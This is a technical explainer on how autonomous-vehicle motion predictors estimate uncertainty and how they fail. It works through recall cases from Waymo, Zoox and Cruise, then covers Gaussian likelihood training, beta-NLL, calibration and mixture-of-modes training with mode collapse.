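# Detecting failures of motion prediction in autonomous vehicles from uncertainty estimates

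## What a motion predictor outputs and how it can fail

An autonomous vehicle's motion predictor forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It starts from objects that the vehicle's sensors have already detected, such as the car ahead or a cyclist at the kerb. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, then has to avoid the predicted positions. Most predictors also give a numerical estimate of each forecast's uncertainty, which engineers would like to use to catch a bad forecast before the vehicle acts on it.

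Bad forecasts have caused collisions. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. A driverless Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo robotaxi struck the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had riders, the relative speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

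Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a defect notice filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 444 vehicles and describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion. The pickup was facing backwards with its front wheels turned to one side, so it held a constant angle to the tow truck and never fell in behind it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a blog post on the filing, attributes the error to this "persistent orientation mismatch". Waymo began sending out corrected software nine days after the collisions. The company has not published what its predictor output that day. A natural guess is that the forecast relied on the direction the pickup was facing, which is a good cue for almost every other vehicle on the road.

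A newer and much more ordinary case occurred on 8 April 2025, when an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a Zoox vehicle travelling at more than 40 mph while another car edges out of a driveway at right angles to its lane and then stops. In that situation, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, meaning that the forecast was wrong and also carried too little uncertainty. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected the car to move forward, but the other driver had stopped to yield. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

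### Inputs, outputs and the planner

A predictor typically receives the past track of the road user whose future it forecasts, meaning positions, headings and speeds over the last second or two. It receives the same information for nearby road users, since a car's next move depends on the gap in front of it and on who is about to cross. It also receives a map with lane centrelines, crossings and often the state of the traffic lights.

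The forecast usually reaches 3 to 8 seconds ahead. Among public datasets for comparing predictors, the horizon is 3 seconds in Argoverse 1, 6 in nuScenes and 8 in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The planner needs a long horizon so that the vehicle can brake gently for a conflict ahead. Slowing to a stop from 40 mph at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes about 6 seconds and 53 metres.

A motion predictor outputs a small set of trajectories, often six, for a single road user. Each trajectory, called a mode, is one distinct possible future, written as a list of positions at fixed time steps. The predictor gives each mode a probability and usually gives each position a standard deviation, which expresses how far off the position might be. Some predictors also give a probability to each maneuver, a named class of behaviour such as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping.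 The probabilities add up to one over the listed options, which in an ordinary predictor do not include "something else".

The planner generates candidate paths for its own vehicle, evaluates each one under every mode, and weights the results by the modes' probabilities. Those probabilities can change which path it chooses, as some invented numbers for a scene like the one in Las Vegas show. Suppose braking hard has a penalty of 2 whatever the other car does, while steering to one side has a penalty of 1 if the other car pulls out and 20 if it stops. If the probability that it stops is p, steering has an expected penalty of 1 × (1 − p) + 20 × p, or 1 + 19p, which is below 2 only when p is under about 5%. The planner therefore steers if the predictor gives stopping a 2% chance and brakes if it gives stopping a 20% chance, even though pulling out is the most likely maneuver in both cases.

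Planners repeat this calculation several times a second, so later forecasts can correct many early mistakes. If the vehicle is going too fast, however, the corrected forecast arrives too late. Zoox found in simulation that its problem arose only above 40 mph, and it resumed driverless service on slower roads before the fix was released.

It is often hard for outsiders to tell which part of the software failed. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of cars running the automated driving system of Avride, another robotaxi developer. The problems listed in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) include cars not slowing for vehicles entering their lane. A bad forecast, a missed detection or a planner with too little caution could each cause that behaviour. The agency describes "inappropriate assertiveness" but does not attribute the crashes to prediction. The Waymo and Zoox recalls are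 better evidence of prediction failures because the companies themselves traced the error to the predictor.

### Measuring the error

The standard error measures all use the distance between the road user's predicted and actual positions at each time step. This distance is d₁ at the first step and d_T at the last step of the horizon.

- Average displacement error: ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T
- Final displacement error: FDE = d_T
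- minADE: the ADE of whichever mode came closest to what happened

Suppose a car approaches a crossroads at 6 metres per second. The predictor outputs two modes, going straight with probability 0.7 and turning left with probability 0.3, and the car turns left. Positions are written as (forward, left), in metres from the car's location at the time of the forecast.

| Time | Actual position | Straight on (0.7) | Error | Left turn (0.3) | Error |
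|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 m | (6, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (12, 1) | (12, 0) | 1 m | (12, 2) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (15, 4) | (18, 0) | 5 m | (15, 5) | 1 m |
| 4 s | (18, 8) | (24, 0) | 10 m | (18, 10) | 2 m |

The straight-on mode has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4 metres and an FDE of 10 metres. The left-turn mode has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2 metres. So minADE is 1 metre, which looks like a good forecast, although the predictor's top-ranked mode was 10 metres off after four seconds.

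Benchmarks use minADE because a predictor should not be penalized for including a plausible future that did not occur. But a planner cannot know in advance which mode will be closest to the actual trajectory. minADE also ignores the probabilities assigned to the modes, and adding modes can never make the score worse, so two values are comparable only when both predictors were allowed the same number of modes.

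None of the three measures shows much about how dangerous an error is. An error of 1.5 metres along a clear lane rarely matters, but the same error sideways may mean predicting that a cyclist will be beside the vehicle when they will be in front of it.

### Three kinds of failure

In the table, the predictor ranked the wrong maneuver first. It did predict a left turn close to the actual one, but gave it less than half the probability of going straight. The planner could still have allowed for the turn. The Las Vegas collision looks like a failure of this kind, with the software putting too much weight on "proceeds" and too little on "stops". Zoox has not said whether the outputs included a stopping trajectory.

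A predictor can also fail because none of its modes matches the true future. Suppose the same car brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared because a child has run out, and stops after 6 metres. The straight-on mode now has an ADE of 9.4 metres and the left-turn mode 8.4 metres, so even minADE is large. Changing the probabilities of the two modes would not have helped. The pickup in Phoenix may well be another example, since it travelled steadily in a direction it was not facing, and a predictor fitted to normal traffic would have been unlikely to include such a path among its modes.

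In other cases the predictor forecasts the maneuver correctly but the position badly. If the car goes straight, as forecast, but accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead of holding its speed, then after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds it is 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres ahead of the predicted points, so the ADE is 7.5 metres. A test that checks only the maneuver would mark this forecast correct.

Whether a prediction error counts as a wrong maneuver or a wrong position depends on how finely maneuvers are classified. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, its rear section blocked the car's view of its front section, and then it slowed down. The software kept treating the hidden front section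 as moving forward with the rear section following, and the car braked too late. The forecast had the right maneuver but the wrong position if "continues in its lane" is a single class, but it could count as a wrong maneuver if stopping is a separate class. Test results on failure detection therefore depend a good deal on how testers define failure, including how many metres of error they tolerate.

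The distinction matters for detection because the maneuver probabilities help assess whether the predictor ranked the maneuvers correctly, while the spread around each predicted position helps assess whether that position is accurate. Both describe only the futures the predictor listed, even when the true future is not among them.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A car approaches the end of a road at a T-junction, where it must turn left or right, and its indicator is off. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 such approaches, half going left and half going right. The best possible forecast from these inputs is an even split, and another 10,000 examples would not change it. Researchers use the term data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, for the spread in possible futures that remains however much training data there is. This uncertainty depends on the inputs, so if the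 driver indicates and the predictor can use the signal, much of it disappears.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. It arises in scenes unlike anything in the training data, such as a truck being towed backwards and askew behind another truck. The future of such a scene may be quite easy to foresee. A person who watched the pickup in Phoenix for a few seconds would probably have guessed that it would keep moving the same way. The predictor lacks a grasp of the scene, which examples of vehicles towed at odd angles could supply. The repeat collision fits this reading, because a gap common to both cars' software would produce the same error in both within minutes, while chance would not obviously do so.

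A planner should respond differently to each case. At the T-junction, it can trust the forecast to describe what may happen. It can choose a path that is safe whether the car turns left or right, perhaps slow down slightly, and wait half a second to see which way the car turns. It should not stop, because such junctions are common, and a vehicle that stopped at every one would be useless and a hazard to the traffic behind it.

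In the unfamiliar scene, a path that is safe under every listed mode may still be unsafe, because the listed modes may be wrong. The planner does better to ignore them and use cruder limits, such as how far an object of that size and speed could move in the next two seconds. It can slow down, leave more room on every side, or call a remote operator. These responses make the ride slower and less comfortable, so they make sense only if the vehicle can tell such scenes from ordinary junctions. Many scenes contain both kinds of uncertainty, such as a junction with a strange layout where a car could go either way.

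### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a vehicle meets in use and those in its training data. A scene that differs in this way is called out-of-distribution. The inputs may be different, such as a new city, heavy snow, or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. People may also behave differently when the inputs look the same. For example, drivers in one city may let pedestrians cross where drivers in another would keep going. A predictor trained in the first city would then be wrong in the second, even on scenes that look familiar, and checking the inputs alone could not reveal this in advance.

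The difference between a familiar scene and a shifted one is a matter of degree. No two junctions are identical, so a predictor must handle small differences to be useful, and it often handles large ones too. On a snow-covered motorway in a country absent from the training data, most cars still hold their lane at a steady speed, so a predictor that extends their tracks in a straight line will do well. An alarm that fired on every unfamiliar scene would fire there even though the predictions were good.

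Predictors can also fail in common situations. Cars often edge out of driveways, yet Zoox's software could confidently make a wrong prediction when one did. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise traced the cause of its error to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Whether a scene is hard to predict therefore depends on the version of the predictor as well as on the scene. A list of rare situations drawn up for one release may miss the failures of the next.

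## How a network learns to output a standard deviation

A recorded drive shows only the path each road user took, not how much that path might have varied, so nobody can label a scene with the correct standard deviation. A network can still learn to output one. For each future position, it outputs a mean m, which is its forecast, and a standard deviation s, and the training loss compares both with the recorded position y.

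The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to what happened. For a single coordinate, such as metres to the left, most predictors use a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with density

p(y) = exp(−(y − m)² / (2s²)) / (s√(2π))

Minus the logarithm of this is log s + (y − m)² / (2s²) + ½ log 2π. The last term is a constant and has no effect on training, which leaves

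NLL = log s + (y − m)² / (2s²)

Increasing s shrinks the second term, which penalises error, but raises the first. The loss is lowest when s equals the error. For example, if the forecast is off by 2 metres, the loss is 7.3 when s is 0.5 metres, 2.0 when s is 1 metre, 1.2 when s is 2 metres and 1.5 when s is 4 metres.

The network can match s only to the typical error across scenes it does not distinguish, because the error in each scene depends on a future that is not in the network's input. Suppose a group of such scenes all receive the same m and s, and let M be the average of (y − m)² over the group. The average loss is log s + M / (2s²). Its slope with respect to s is 1/s − M/s³, which is zero when s² = M. The best s² is therefore the mean squared error of m over the group. The best m is the group's average recorded position, and M is then the variance of the recorded positions.

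The grouping depends on the network as well as the scenes. At a T-junction, a network that doesn't use indicators keeps left and right turns in one group, so s stays large even when the driver is signalling. This means s approximates data uncertainty only to the extent that the network uses the relevant information in its inputs.

David Nix and Andreas Weigend described this kind of training in 1994. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied it to deep networks that estimate the depth at every pixel in a photograph. These networks output the logarithm of s² instead of s, which guarantees a positive variance and avoids dividing by zero. The learned variance was high for distant points, on reflective surfaces and along the edges of objects, all places where depth is hard to estimate from one photograph.

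An early use in driving came from Uber, where Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues trained a predictor on 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix (*Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*, 2018). It output two coordinates and one standard deviation for each of 30 steps over the next 3 seconds. Developers still train predictors this way. Chugh and Dorn use the Gaussian NLL to train a predictor of traffic on German motorways (*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, 2026). Their network outputs a mean and variance for each vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into a spread of positions.

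### Two coordinates and many time steps

A position on the road has two coordinates, and their errors can be linked. Take a car driving north-east whose path is clear but whose speed is not. If it ends up further north than predicted, it will also end up further east. A Gaussian in two coordinates describes this with a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the two variances s_x² and s_y² and a correlation ρ between −1 and 1. Writing e for the vector of errors in the two coordinates, the loss becomes

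NLL = ½ log |Σ| + ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. Written out in full, as in *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026), and again without the constant, this is

NLL = log s_x + log s_y + ½ log(1 − ρ²) + z / (2(1 − ρ²))

with z = (e_x/s_x)² + (e_y/s_y)² − 2ρ(e_x/s_x)(e_y/s_y). If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to two one-coordinate losses added together.

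Suppose the north-east-bound car has a standard deviation of 4 metres along its path and 1 metre across it. In north and east coordinates, both standard deviations are 2.9 metres and their correlation is 0.88, which gives a long, thin ellipse along the lane. A predictor that fixes the correlation ρ at zero would output a circle with a radius of 2.9 metres, which extends well into the next lane. Aligning the axes with the car's current heading avoids this problem on a straight road but not in a turn.

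Even so, many predictors simplify the covariance matrix. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) keeps all five numbers for each position (two means, two standard deviations and a correlation). *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) drops the correlation, and *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) uses one s for both coordinates. According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026), developers often go further and fix the covariance in advance. A fixed covariance is the same in every scene, so it cannot help find scenes where the forecast is bad.

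One reason to simplify is that it can be hard to train a network to output larger matrices. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) tried to output full covariance matrices for the points of a road map, but often got matrices that do not describe any valid distribution. It settled on a more restricted form after several numerical remedies failed.

The meaning of s also depends on small choices in the loss. Djuric and colleagues scored the distance d between the predicted and actual positions with log s + d² / (2s²), so the best s² is the mean squared distance. The loss for a two-coordinate Gaussian with a single s has 2 log s instead, which halves the best s². Two predictors with identical errors could therefore output standard deviations that differ by a factor of 1.4.

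The loss for a whole trajectory is the sum of the NLLs at every time step. Summing them is equivalent to multiplying the densities, which is correct only if the errors at different steps are independent given the scene. In a predictor with several modes, the same assumption applies within each mode. Wiederer and colleagues write it out as a product of independent Gaussians.

Real errors are strongly correlated from one step to the next. A car that is 3 metres ahead of its forecast now will still be about 3 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. Assuming independence does little harm to s at any one step, because the best value there depends only on the errors at that step, but it distorts probabilities for the whole path. Suppose a planner calculates a 2% chance of collision at each of ten consecutive steps. The chance of at least one collision would be 18% if the steps were independent,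 but 2% if the errors were perfectly correlated.

In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) measured how much ignoring these links worsens forecasts of pedestrians in a Y-shaped corridor. Their simplest version treated all errors as unrelated and had an average NLL (lower is better) between −33 and −39 across four settings. A version that linked time steps averaged between −50 and −58. Results varied widely from case to case, but the linked version had the better average in all four settings.

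### One Gaussian for two futures

A Gaussian has a single peak, but traffic often has several plausible outcomes. Suppose cars reaching a fork end up 10 metres to the left or right with equal chance, and the inputs don't indicate which. The best m is the average outcome, 0. Every recorded car is 10 metres from that point, so the mean squared error is 100 square metres and the best s is 10 metres.

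The most likely position under this forecast is 0, where no car ends up. The density there is 0.040 per metre, compared with 0.024 at each of the two places where cars do end up. Training still pushes the forecast to the middle, because centring it on one side would increase the loss. With m at 10 metres to the right, the errors are 0 and 20 metres, the best s is 14.1 metres, and the average loss rises from 2.80 to 3.15.

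Suppose that cars cross an open square with no lanes and end up scattered across it, most of them near the middle, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The network outputs m = 0 and s = 10 metres, as it did at the fork. The average loss depends on the recorded positions only through their mean and variance, so any two situations that share both will get the same output. A planner would need to treat the fork and the square very differently, because the middle is the safest place to be at the fork but the most dangerous in the square.

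The problem grows with the prediction horizon, because cars that are still side by side after one second may be on different roads after six. Djuric and colleagues retrained their single-trajectory predictor to look 6 seconds ahead and found that its error rose steeply beyond the first few seconds, which they attributed to cars having several possible futures. Most later predictors instead use a mixture of Gaussians, one for each mode.

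### When hard cases stay badly fitted

Training does not always reach the best values of m and s. A network improves in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the size of each step. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the mean m is (m − y) / s², so a large s makes the forecast slow to improve.

Early in training, the forecast for an easy scene, such as a car following its lane, might be off by 0.1 metres, with s already down to 0.1 metres. The forecast for a hard scene might be off by 10 metres, with s up to 10 metres. The gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude error / s², which is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 for the easy scene and 10 / 100 = 0.1 for the hard one. The hard scene therefore has a hundredth of the easy scene's influence, even though its forecast needs more correction. As the easy scenes improve, their s shrinks and the imbalance grows. Training on plain squared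 error would instead give the hard scene a hundred times the influence of the easy one.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the fault on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. The same network trained on the NLL had still not fitted part of the curve after 10 million updates, and it predicted a large s there. By then, points in that part had about a hundredth of the weight they would have had if all points were weighted equally.

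In such a case, s is large because the network has not learned the pattern, not because the data are random, and the output does not show which is the cause. When Seitzer and colleagues used the NLL to train networks to predict how a pushed object slides, the networks likewise failed to learn a fraction of the examples. These turned out to be the most important ones, in which something physically interesting happened. The equivalent in traffic could plausibly be cut-ins and sudden stops, though the paper did not test motion prediction.

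Their repair, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by s raised to the power 2β:

β-NLL = s^(2β) × [log s + (y − m)² / (2s²)]

Training treats the multiplier as a fixed number, so it changes how much each example counts, but no gradient reaches s through it. The gradient on the mean becomes (m − y) / s^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL gradient, and at β = 1 the mean trains as it would on squared error. At β = 0.5 the two scenes above produce equal gradients on the mean, since 0.1 / 0.1 and 10 / 10 are both 1. The multiplier doesn't change the best values of m and s.

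With β at 0.5, the typical error on the sliding-object task fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. β-NLL improves s less consistently. When estimating depth from photographs, networks trained with β-NLL made slightly better forecasts but assigned the true depths a lower likelihood than networks trained with the ordinary loss. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with β at 0.5 and say that no single loss suits every task.

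Kendall and Gal describe the shrinking gradient of the ordinary NLL as an advantage, because it stops mislabelled or very noisy examples from spoiling the fit. But it can do harm when the error is large because an example is difficult rather than noisy, and the loss cannot distinguish the two.

More recent tests also found this fault. In *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a network trained on the ordinary loss explained only 16% of the variance in a standard dataset called Kin8nm. Choosing the best of ten training runs raised this to 58%, training for longer instead raised it to 51%, and using β-NLL raised it to 95%. *Halo* (2026), however, presents evidence that learning s alongside m can also improve the point forecast, although its Gaussian version uses β-NLL because the ordinary loss is less stable.

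The Uber predictor probably had the same problem. Djuric and colleagues report that training with s from scratch "did not give satisfactory results", but they don't say why. They first trained a network to output only positions, then added s and continued training. This order lets the forecast become accurate before s can suppress the gradient, and it reduced the average error slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71 metres.

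Training can also make s too small. A network large enough to fit every training example exactly has errors near zero on all of them, so further training only reduces s. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes how s then shrinks towards zero at an accelerating rate, even though errors on new data remain as large as before. β-NLL does not fix this, and a network trained with it remained overconfident in a test outside driving (*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, 2026). Fitting s to errors on examples that were not used to fit m does seem to help, since those errors resemble the ones the network will make in use.

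### Calibration

If the predicted distribution is Gaussian and its standard deviation is right, 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. A predictor is well calibrated when the observed rates match the predicted ones. If only 50% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation, the predictor is overconfident, and if 85% do, it is underconfident.

Engineers check this by running the predictor on recorded scenes it did not train on, dividing each error by the predicted s, and calculating the share of results below 1. They repeat this for other probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and plot the observed share against the expected one in a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated predictor lies on the diagonal. Djuric and colleagues found that their predictor was close to the diagonal 3 seconds ahead and slightly underconfident 1 second ahead.

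For a Gaussian in one coordinate, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean. In two coordinates, the ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains only 39% of outcomes, because an outcome can miss in either coordinate. An ellipse that contains 68% has to be about 1.5 times as wide in each direction. Someone who expects 68% of outcomes inside the smaller ellipse would mistake a calibrated predictor for an overconfident one.

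Calibration is measured over many scenes, so a predictor can be well calibrated even if its s is wrong in every one. Suppose there are 1,000 test scenes, with errors under 1 metre in 680 of them and over 5 metres in the other 320. A predictor that outputs s = 3 metres every time has exactly 68% of outcomes within one s, but s is too large in every easy scene and too small in every hard one. Because s never changes, it can't help a vehicle detect failures. Checking turns, cyclists or wet roads separately would expose the problem with this predictor, but each check would still average over many scenes. Calibration can't be checked for a single scene, because the scene happens only once and nobody can count how often its outcome falls within one s.

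Real predictors show the same gap. Chugh and Dorn compared two versions of their own motorway predictor with an earlier one called cVMDx. To measure calibration, they averaged the difference between stated and observed rates over 19 levels of probability. cVMDx was the best calibrated, with an average difference of 0.10, but the correlation between its uncertainty and its actual error was only 0.05, so high uncertainty was almost no indication of a bad forecast. The better calibrated of the other two had a difference of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.33. That correlation is still modest, but it may understate the link because it compares a variance in square metres with an error in metres.

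Engineers can often repair calibration after training by multiplying every s by the same factor. If fewer than 68% of outcomes fall within one s of the prediction, a factor of 1.5 might bring the rate up to 68%. Conformal prediction uses held-out scenes to choose a factor that reaches a target rate on average. But multiplying every s by the same factor leaves the scenes in the same order of uncertainty, so it can't fix a predictor that ranks them poorly.

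### Scenes without training data

The training loss is a sum over training scenes, so it depends on s only through the network's outputs in those scenes. Two networks could give identical outputs in every training scene, yet for a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which never appears in the training data, one could output s = 0.5 metres and the other s = 50 metres. Their training losses would be identical, so training gives no reason to prefer either. The argument that s² settles at the mean squared error doesn't apply to the pickup, because there are no recorded errors to average.

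The network will still output a value of s in a new scene. Because all scenes share the same weights, that value depends on which training scenes produce similar activity inside the network. If the towed pickup produces activity similar to that of an ordinary pickup in a clear lane, s will probably be small. Calibration tests cannot catch this unless the test drives include such scenes.

Kendall and Gal tested this in 2017 by training a depth-estimation network on outdoor photographs and running it on indoor ones. The average learned variance was 0.485 on outdoor test images and 0.461 on indoor ones, so by this measure its predictions were slightly more certain on the unfamiliar images. A separate estimate of model uncertainty, which they obtained by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, rose from 2.78 to 4.87. Chugh and Dorn's 2026 predictor likewise adds a separate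 estimate of model uncertainty to the learned variance.

A second experiment by Kendall and Gal gave the opposite result. They trained a network to label the pixels of street scenes and ran it on indoor images, and its measure of data uncertainty rose from 0.111 to 0.264. They nevertheless conclude that data uncertainty does not increase in unfamiliar situations, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. The loss does not determine whether data uncertainty rises or falls in those situations.

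## How maneuver probabilities and mixtures represent several futures

Most predictors give each mode its own Gaussians and its own probability, so that the predicted distribution doesn't peak in the empty middle of a fork. The combined distribution is a mixture. In 1994, Christopher Bishop described networks that output mixtures and called them mixture density networks.

For K modes and T time steps, Wiederer and colleagues write the density of a recorded trajectory y as a weighted sum:

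p(y) = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_K L_K

L_k = N(y₁; m_k1, Σ_k1) × … × N(y_T; m_kT, Σ_kT)

Here π_k is the probability of mode k, and each N is a Gaussian density at one time step, with mean m and covariance Σ. The training loss is the mixture NLL, −log p(y). The network outputs a raw score a_k for each mode and applies the softmax function, π_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)), which makes the probabilities positive and ensures they add up to one.

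In the fork example, if the cars on each branch scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the best single Gaussian has m = 0 and s = 10.05 metres. Two modes at −10 and +10 metres, each with probability 0.5 and s = 1 metre, fit the same cars much better, reducing the average loss, without the constant, from 2.81 to 1.19. The density at the centre of each branch rises from 0.024 to 0.20 per metre. Midway between the branches, it falls from 0.040 to almost zero, so a planner can detect that this area is empty.

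The total variance is the same in both descriptions, but the mixture splits it into two parts. With m̄ as the average of the modes' means, weighted by their probabilities,

total variance = Σ π_k s_k² + Σ π_k (m_k − m̄)²

The first sum is the variance within the modes, here 1 square metre. The second is the variance between them, here 100, for a total of 101. If 90% of the cars went right, the variance between the modes would fall to 36, and the variance within them would still be 1.

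### How the modes share each training example

Under the mixture NLL, every mode learns from every recorded trajectory, but not equally. The share of mode k is

r_k = π_k L_k / (π₁L₁ + … + π_K L_K)

which is the probability, going by the network's current outputs, that the trajectory came from mode k. In one coordinate, the gradient with respect to the mode's mean is r_k (m_k − y) / s_k², the single-Gaussian gradient multiplied by the share. The gradient with respect to the raw score a_k is π_k − r_k, so a mode's probability goes up when it explains the trajectory better than that probability implied. At the fork the two modes are far apart, each car's shares are practically 1 and 0, and π_k settles at the fraction of cars that took each branch.

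L_k multiplies the densities at all the time steps, so long trajectories push the shares towards 1 and 0 even when the modes are close together. For example, suppose two modes have equal probability and equal s, and one is exact at each of 30 steps while the other is off by one standard deviation in one coordinate at each step. The first mode's share is then e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times the second's. This ratio is exaggerated because real errors at successive steps are correlated.

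### Named maneuvers, anchors and learned modes

Developers can define the modes by hand as named maneuvers. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) defines six maneuvers for motorway driving by combining three sideways options (keep lane, change left, change right) with two speed options (normal driving and braking). A car counted as changing lanes within 4 seconds of crossing the line, and as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds was below 80% of its current speed.

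These rules label every training example with the maneuver that took place, so Deo and Trivedi could replace the mixture NLL with a simpler loss, −log π_true − log L_true. This loss trains only the true maneuver's Gaussians, and it trains the probabilities as an ordinary classifier. The probabilities can then be checked against the recordings. About 30% of the scenes where the network assigns a 30% probability to a left lane change should contain one.

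The six-maneuver version improved the NLL at 5 seconds to 4.22, from 4.51 for the same network with a single Gaussian. The typical error of its top-ranked maneuver was slightly worse, at 4.52 metres against 4.37. Squared error favours a forecast that averages the possible futures, and the top-ranked maneuver is sometimes the wrong one.

The network has one softmax for lateral maneuvers and another for speed, and it multiplies their probabilities, which treats the two choices as independent. Deo and Trivedi mention a driver who is closing fast on a slower car and will either brake or change lanes. If half of such drivers brake and half change lanes, each softmax can at best predict an even split, and the product gives 25% to each of four combinations. One of these is staying in the lane without braking, which would end in a collision. A single softmax over all six maneuvers would avoid this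 problem.

Maneuver classes designed for motorways don't work at junctions. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses four classes meant for any road: going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. It labels each recorded track by applying thresholds to the changes in position, speed and heading.

Anchors are a finer-grained alternative. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), a predictor from Waymo, starts from the same fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors, in every scene. The network gives each anchor a probability, shifts its points to suit the scene and adds an uncertainty to each point. *MultiPath++* (2021), the successor to *MultiPath*, notes that the set has to be large because most anchors fit any given scene badly, so most get a low probability and are wasted. It therefore learns its anchors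 during training, as vectors inside the network rather than paths on the road.

Most later predictors learn their modes during training. Wayformer and MTR, two widely used designs, start with 64 modes and reduce them to about six for the planner. These modes have no predefined names, and the training data isn't labelled with them, so the training method must include another way to match each example to the mode it should train.

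### Mode collapse and training only the closest mode

Training with the mixture NLL alone divides each example among the modes through the shares r_k, but it often fails to separate them. Suppose training at the fork starts with modes at −2 and +2 metres, each with s = 10 metres and probability 0.5. The right-hand mode has a share of 0.6 in a car that goes right, 8 metres away from it, and a share of 0.4 in a car that goes left, 12 metres away. Each car pulls the mode towards itself in proportion to share times distance, which is 4.8 in both cases, so the pulls cancel and the mode stays where it is. The spread s can't shrink much either, because the cars are still about 10 metres away. The two modes remain near-copies of the single Gaussian, a failure known as mode collapse.

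The usual remedy is to train only the mode closest to the recorded trajectory, called winner-take-all training. If c is the closest mode, the loss is −log π_c − log L_c. In the example, cars that go right train only the right-hand mode and cars that go left train only the left-hand mode, so the modes move to +10 and −10 metres. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* shows that this amounts to K-means clustering, in which each cluster centre moves to the average of the points nearest to it.

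But a mode that is never the closest to the observed outcome gets no training. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) showed how this leaves some predicted trajectories where they started, while another sits halfway between two real outcomes. An earlier fix also trained every losing mode slightly on each example, which drew the modes that never won into the middle and created a false mode there.

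Their own remedy has a sampling stage and a fitting stage. In the sampling stage, a network outputs 40 candidate positions. Each recorded outcome trains all 40 at first, then a shrinking number of the closest ones, until it trains only the single closest. In the fitting stage, a small network divides the candidates among four Gaussians. Each Gaussian's probability is its average share of the candidates, and its variance is the spread between its candidates plus the spread within them, as in the 100 + 1 split at the fork. The two stages then train together on the mixture NLL.

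To test this, Makansi and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, where they knew the true distribution. They measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one.

| How the 40 candidates trained | Distance from true distribution | Error of best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest only | 3.94 | 6.96 |
| Closest, plus a small share for the rest | 2.82 | 7.94 |
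| All at first, narrowing to the closest | 1.89 | 9.84 |

The method with the worst distribution had the best single candidate, so a benchmark that scores only the best trajectory, as minADE does, would have ranked the three methods in the wrong order. The complete two-stage system scored 1.57, compared with 1.83 for an ordinary mixture density network. The gain was less clear on real drone footage of a university campus, where the two-stage system's NLL of 9.33 was better than the ordinary network's 9.71 but only slightly better than the 9.35 of a plain grid of probabilities.

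Recent predictors still have these faults. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) found that a predictor trained on only the closest mode output futures in which both vehicles suddenly drove backwards or stopped, and attributes this to the other modes not being trained. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) notes that distance-based benchmarks do not measure mode collapse and proposes a metric that does.

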